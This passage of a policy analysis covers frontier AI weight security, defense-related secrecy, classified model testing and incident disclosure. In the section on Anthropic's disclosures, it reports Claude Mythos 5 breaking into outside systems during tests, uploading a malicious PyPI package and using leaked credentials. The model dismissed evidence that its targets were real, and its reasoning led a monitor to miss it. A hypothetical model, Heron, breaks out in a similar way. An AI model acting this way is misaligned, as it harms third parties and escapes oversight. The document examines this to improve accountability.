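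The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, even if nobody gets hurt. Licensed private organizations would audit developers and judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate. The draft also includes a section on "federalization" of state laws about AI development, so it might replace parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

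The draft also has gaps. It covers developers with more than $50 million in yearly revenue, so it would exempt the same startup that escapes contract rules. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California uses. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But the theft of weights from a model below the threshold wouldn't be a critical safety incident, however capable the model was.

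Not all labs oppose legislation. OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework in the same week as the draft (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

The most intrusive proposals would put government staff inside the labs. *The Frontier Scenario*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a fictional account of how the group's August 2026 blueprint might work. In the account, 10 to 12 federal examiners work permanently inside a lab, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. The examiners see internal test results and can tell when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes only two. They also make their own estimates of how much research the lab has automated, which officials can compare with the lab's figures. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) also proposes resident examiners.

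Examiners who are in the building every day would be well placed to notice poor security, such as a shared password or a forgotten copy of the weights. But the five risks in the fictional lab's safety framework don't include theft, so the examiners' job would have to explicitly include security. Examiners also need the power and the will to act. The Federal Reserve's supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but didn't get the bank to fix them in time.

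| Approach | Who must comply | Would it cover Kestrel? | Security standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Companies with a Pentagon agreement | Probably not | Set by the Pentagon, very strict for the most capable models | Not yet decided |
| SB 53 | Large developers | Yes, if Kestrel used enough computing power | Chosen by the lab | State officials, mostly after something goes wrong |
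| Great American AI Act draft | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | Yes, on the same condition | Chosen by the lab, judged by an auditor | Licensed private auditors |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | Developers above computing and spending thresholds | Yes, for safety tests; less clear for theft | Federal minimum for safety; unclear for theft | Resident federal examiners |

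The laws and bills cover more labs, but Section 1513 has the most demanding goal. In it, Congress told the Pentagon to require protection similar to that of national security systems, while neither SB 53 nor the definitions in the federal draft set a minimum level of protection for weights.

### How a contract standard could spread

The best argument for contracts is that the Pentagon could write that missing standard now. Section 1513 gives it the authority to do so for models it acquires, and Hegseth's "any lawful use" order shows how quickly it can introduce a new contract term. Congress has no finished bill, and even after a law passed, officials would have to write detailed rules before labs had to change anything.

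Other organizations could then copy the standard. Civilian agencies have already proposed contract rules for CUI that resemble the Pentagon's. Banks and hospitals could ask a lab to meet the same requirements before they trust it with their data, and insurers could charge a lab more if it didn't meet them.

If a lab copied the Pentagon's standard into its published framework, California's SB 53 would require the lab to follow it for every model the framework covered, including unreleased ones. That requirement would remain even if the Pentagon later canceled the lab's contract. The law's fines are small, but a public finding that a lab had broken its own security promises could worry customers and investors.

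Labs are most likely to copy the measures that cost little, such as better login systems and faster incident reports, so these could spread through the industry without a law. Hardware limits on copying weights and much tighter access for researchers would slow a lab down, so labs would probably have to adopt them together. Contracts can't make that happen while some labs have no Pentagon work and others can give it up. Congress could, with a fairly short law requiring every lab above a certain size to meet the standard the Pentagon had already written.

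## Secrecy from defense work and outside scrutiny of model safety

Defense work may make a lab's models harder to steal, but it can also make it harder for outsiders to find out when those models behave dangerously. Independent researchers, customers and legislators depend on what labs publish and what their employees are willing to say. Labs already withhold a lot for commercial reasons, and government work adds restrictions, some of which bind employees for life.

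### What employees and companies agree to keep secret

Maya's nondisclosure agreement with the government, Standard Form 312, binds her for life unless the government releases her in writing. If she isn't sure whether something is classified, she has to ask an official before she tells anyone. The government can claim any money she makes from an unauthorized disclosure.

Access to compartmented intelligence requires a second agreement, which includes a duty of prepublication review. Before Maya publishes anything that might draw on such intelligence, even a novel, she has to submit it to the responsible agency, which has 30 working days to reply. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without review, even though the government hadn't argued that the book contained classified information.

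These agreements don't stop Maya from discussing her commercial work, but it can overlap with her classified work. Suppose she notices that Heron, the model her lab sells to businesses and the Pentagon, invents sources when it reads long intelligence reports. She then finds the same fault in the commercial version, using public documents. She could probably publish the second result, but she would have to be sure that no detail came from the classified work. A cautious researcher might drop the paper, and nobody outside the lab would know.

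Defense contracts also restrict what companies themselves can disclose. On a classified contract, Part 117 requires a lab to get government approval before it publicly releases even unclassified information about the contract. Many unclassified contracts include a similar clause, *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016). Officials use it when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive to release. The contractor may not give outsiders any unclassified information about the contract or "any program related to this contract" without written approval. It must request approval at least 10 business days before the planned release, but the clause sets no deadline for the answer. Subcontractors must send their requests through the main contractor.

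The clause has exceptions for information already public and for work that the contracting officer has declared in writing to be fundamental research. The second exception can't apply to a project that involves covered defense information, so it wouldn't help a lab that trained a model on restricted repair manuals.

Few companies seem to ask for approval. PRIA's *Defense Department Extends Administrative Data Collection Again* (2026) gives the Pentagon's estimate of about 415 responses a year from 280 contractors, at three hours each. The paperwork is light, but the estimate doesn't cover how often officials refuse or how many contractors decide it's easier to say nothing.

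The clause would cover a lab's tests of a Heron version adapted for the Army. It probably wouldn't cover tests the lab ran on the commercial Heron for its own purposes, although a cautious lawyer might read "related" more broadly. The 2025 awards to four labs may not include the clause, because they were other transaction agreements.

Need-to-know rules also divide people inside the lab. Two cleared engineers on different projects might each see Heron do something odd and not be free to tell each other. The lab's main safety team, most of whom have no clearance, might not hear about either case. Safety researchers often learn the most from seeing the same fault in several places, so this separation could hide a pattern even if everyone follows the rules.

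### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump extended government secrecy to the testing of commercial models with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He told agencies to build a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can help officials pick those partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license.

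In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray described putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI as a significant choice. The order's nondisclosure terms seem meant mainly to protect the labs' secrets while officials have the models. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to report anything to Congress or the public. If an assessment is classified, only the lab's cleared staff can read it, so the engineers who could fix a problem it describes might learn little more than that the problem exists.

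Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the start of August, and the White House decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Defense One described this as work on "secret safety measures" (Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). People briefed on the framework gave some details to Axios for *Scoop* (2026):

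- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term.
- It excludes open models.
- During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

The storage and logging terms would protect the copy under review in the weeks before its release, when few of the contract rules apply to it. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so an earlier version, or a model like Kestrel that the lab never plans to sell, might not get this protection.

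Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right coalition had asked the White House to publish the AI review framework, and that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs had complained about the secrecy in August. Critics feared that the government was quietly giving the largest companies a head start. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system.

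That label may be too strong for a voluntary scheme, but the government had already shown that it could take a model off the market. The Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5 for all its customers. Officials used criteria "the public has never seen", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Outsiders can't tell whether a secret test was too strict or too lenient, or whether officials applied it equally to every lab.

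Other government testers have come under pressure. In May, the Commerce Department's testing center agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (AI Law Wiki (2026)). By November, officials at what appears to be the same center under a new name had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which said this raised concerns about the center's independence. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American systems were secure (Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). That request is sensible in that a model that is good at hacking is dangerous to unpatched systems, but it would delay one of the few capable testers outside the US government.

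### What classified testing can do

Some dangers are very hard to test in public. An outside researcher can ask a model how to build a nuclear weapon but can't lawfully check the answer against real designs. That check requires people with security clearances, which is why NSM-25, Biden's 2024 memorandum, already included classified tests of AI models for nuclear risks.

Publishing the most realistic cyber tests could also help attackers, because those tests might use flaws that nobody has fixed yet or a copy of a real military network. A secret test stays useful for longer, because developers can't train their models to pass it.

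*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a broader case for the benchmark. It argues that any serious system for reviewing models, voluntary or not, needs a way to tell when a model has become dangerous, and that the order starts to build one. In its view, the government would be better off with a classified measurement than with a public debate without any measurement.

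Clearances also let labs receive intelligence they couldn't get otherwise. The NSA might tell a cleared security officer that a foreign intelligence agency is opening accounts in a particular way to probe Heron's safeguards. The officer could then search the lab's records for such accounts. If officials had to make every warning public, they would send fewer, and the foreign agency would change its methods.

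A lab without defense work might not be open either. It could keep its worst test results secret as trade secrets, and no classified tester would see them. Defense ties may therefore let more people know about a danger but leave fewer free to talk about it. Whether that makes the public safer depends on what the people who know can do. Under Executive Order 14409, officials can't make a lab delay a release, although they have other powers, as the Fable 5 order showed.

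### Who may learn that a model broke out

Suppose Maya's lab tests Heron's hacking skills in an environment the lab believes is closed. Heron gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's server. The same weights are also running on a Top Secret network.

Where the problem first appears matters a great deal. The equivalent on the isolated Top Secret network would be Heron breaking into another agency's system there.

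| Who wants to know | If the lab finds it in its own test | If it happens on the Top Secret network |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the system Heron entered | The lab can tell them | Yes, through cleared staff |
| The lab's uncleared safety researchers | Yes | Only what officials release in unclassified form |
| Pentagon staff who rely on Heron | The lab can tell them | Those with a need to know |
| Other labs | The lab can tell them | Cleared staff, if officials agree |
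| Congress | The lab can tell any member | Suitable committees, through secure channels |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Yes, under an agreement with the lab | Only people with clearances and official approval |
| The public | Yes, though perhaps not the link to the classified network | No, unless officials release it |

In the middle column, the lab has to tell almost nobody, though it may tell almost anyone. The 72-hour reporting rule in defense contracts wouldn't apply, because none of the lab's systems involved held controlled unclassified information (CUI). California's SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report if nobody was hurt. S. 4656, the Senate bill on military AI, would add a duty to tell the Pentagon about some behavior of this kind.

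Officials could not easily classify a lab's test of its own model, but the Pentagon could ask the lab to delay publishing the result because it would reveal a weakness in a military system to foreign hackers. That would be a fair request for a few weeks while someone fixed the problem. But a lab that hopes for a larger contract would find it hard to refuse, or to object if the delay lasted a year. Three labs apparently agreed to a much bigger request when the NSA asked them to pause research on cryptography.

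### What Anthropic disclosed

A close public equivalent happened in 2026. On July 30, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests, and it urged other labs to review their own records. OpenAI had disclosed a breakout of its own nine days earlier, and Meta soon followed. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its tests of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

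Anthropic published a longer study in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after finding a fourth case. In all four, a testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it had no internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software that programmers install automatically. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

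Anthropic told the affected organizations and published the full record of the Mythos 5 run so that others could study it. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR can see records beyond those of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

Outside scrutiny helped even before METR reported anything. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed some in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic found the missing records, including the one with the fourth incident, while gathering material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

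Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept stating that it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that the systems were real, and that Mythos 5 had behaved recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Secrecy wouldn't have prevented this correction, since Anthropic's own staff made it, but it would have kept readers of the July report from learning that the reassuring explanation was wrong.

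If the same thing had happened on a classified network, METR would have needed cleared investigators, and researchers elsewhere couldn't have studied the record. Other labs might not have known what to look for in their own tests. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the tool to treat the targets as simulated, a finding relevant to any lab that uses one model to monitor another.

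The comparison is limited because Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon at the time and had less defense business to protect than some rivals. OpenAI is a better test, since it had a contract to supply models for classified operations and still disclosed its incident. Defense ties therefore don't always stop labs from disclosing incidents with their commercial models. But these disclosures were voluntary, and nobody can count the incidents that labs chose not to disclose. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI argued after the breakouts that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reports and powers to investigate serious incidents.

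### If the lab says nothing

An employee who thought Maya's lab was hiding the Heron incident would have some legal protection. Under section 4701 of Title 10, a Pentagon contractor can't punish employees for reporting certain problems, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The protection doesn't depend on a clearance. Employees can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, GAO, a Pentagon official who oversees the contract, law enforcement, or a manager whose job is to investigate misconduct. If the company retaliates, they can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general and may eventually sue.

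The list leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. It's also uncertain whether one break-in during a test is a specific enough danger. The statute was written for contracts and grants, so staff at a lab with only an other transaction agreement may have a weaker claim.

A standard contract clause, FAR 52.203-19, stops contractors from using confidentiality agreements to keep employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to government investigators. General Dynamics Land Systems (2026), a defense manufacturer, includes it in its list of contract terms. But the clause leaves the government's own secrecy agreements in force, including the one Maya signed.

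Maya therefore has to be more careful than an uncleared colleague. She can describe the lab's commercial test to anyone on the list. If she saw the problem on the Top Secret network, she can give the details only to someone authorized to receive them, such as a cleared investigator in an inspector general's office. For work on an intelligence program, she could file an "urgent concern" with the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and an official might argue that this exclusion covers a dispute over whether a model is safe enough.

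Maya could also lose her clearance in retaliation. Federal law prohibits this, but after *Egan*, the 1988 Supreme Court case on clearances, a court would be unlikely to decide whether the official reasons for revoking it were the real ones. She could lose her classified work while she waited for an internal review.

Maya's husband has no clearance, so he has fewer secrets to keep. If his job includes assessing serious risks from the lab's models, SB 53 protects him when he reports a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general or to federal authorities, whether or not the lab does defense work.

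All these routes lead to officials. An inspector general can investigate for months and publish nothing, and a committee that receives classified evidence can't discuss it in public. An employee who follows the correct procedure may never find out whether anyone acted.

### Keeping the details secret and publishing the findings

The government could bring in outside experts without making its tests public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch its errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models first. Centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already have secure buildings and staff experienced in AI and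 cybersecurity, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services under FedRAMP.

This would be a real improvement, and it could start quickly because the centers already have Pentagon contracts. But those contracts make the centers less independent of the Pentagon than of the labs, so a center might hesitate to criticize a model that the Pentagon, its main customer, was eager to use. The government could add a few cleared specialists from groups like METR, although the citizenship rule would exclude some of the best.

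Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what a company does. Companies refused early access to a model could then see why. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that they badly need this. But publishing the criteria would not tell anyone what the tests found.

Officials could write an unclassified summary of each model assessment. It might give the type of danger tested, whether the model crossed the threshold, and whether the lab changed anything before release. The questions and the model's answers would stay secret. One drawback is that publicly identifying models with exceptional hacking skills would show thieves which ones are worth stealing. The NSA could reduce this risk by publishing only after release, when the model's abilities are fairly obvious anyway.

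Congress could receive the parts that are withheld from the public. The Pentagon's rules for excluding a supplier as a supply chain risk already include a procedure that could serve as a template. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) requires officials to send the defense committees a notice, classified or not, that summarizes the risk assessment and explains why milder measures wouldn't work. Officials could send the committees a similar notice when a model on a military network has broken into a system it wasn't supposed to touch. Such a notice would be only as reliable as the assessment behind it, and the trial judge found the Pentagon's assessment of Anthropic unconvincing.

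In most incidents, the safety finding can be separated from the security details. For Heron, the lab could publish how often the model attacked systems outside its task, what evidence it ignored and what reduced the behavior. It could withhold the exact exploit until the affected company fixed the flaw, and never name the classified network. Labs already do something similar with misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains public case studies of operations the company disrupted, while the company shared intelligence about them with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

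This is harder if the finding is sensitive, for example if Heron breaks out only when it reads a certain kind of intelligence report. Officials would then need to describe the fault in general terms, and might reasonably decide that they can't. A contract could at least require them to explain a refusal in writing within, say, 30 days and to review it every few months. The deadline would fit well in the existing disclosure clause, which already sets how early contractors must ask.
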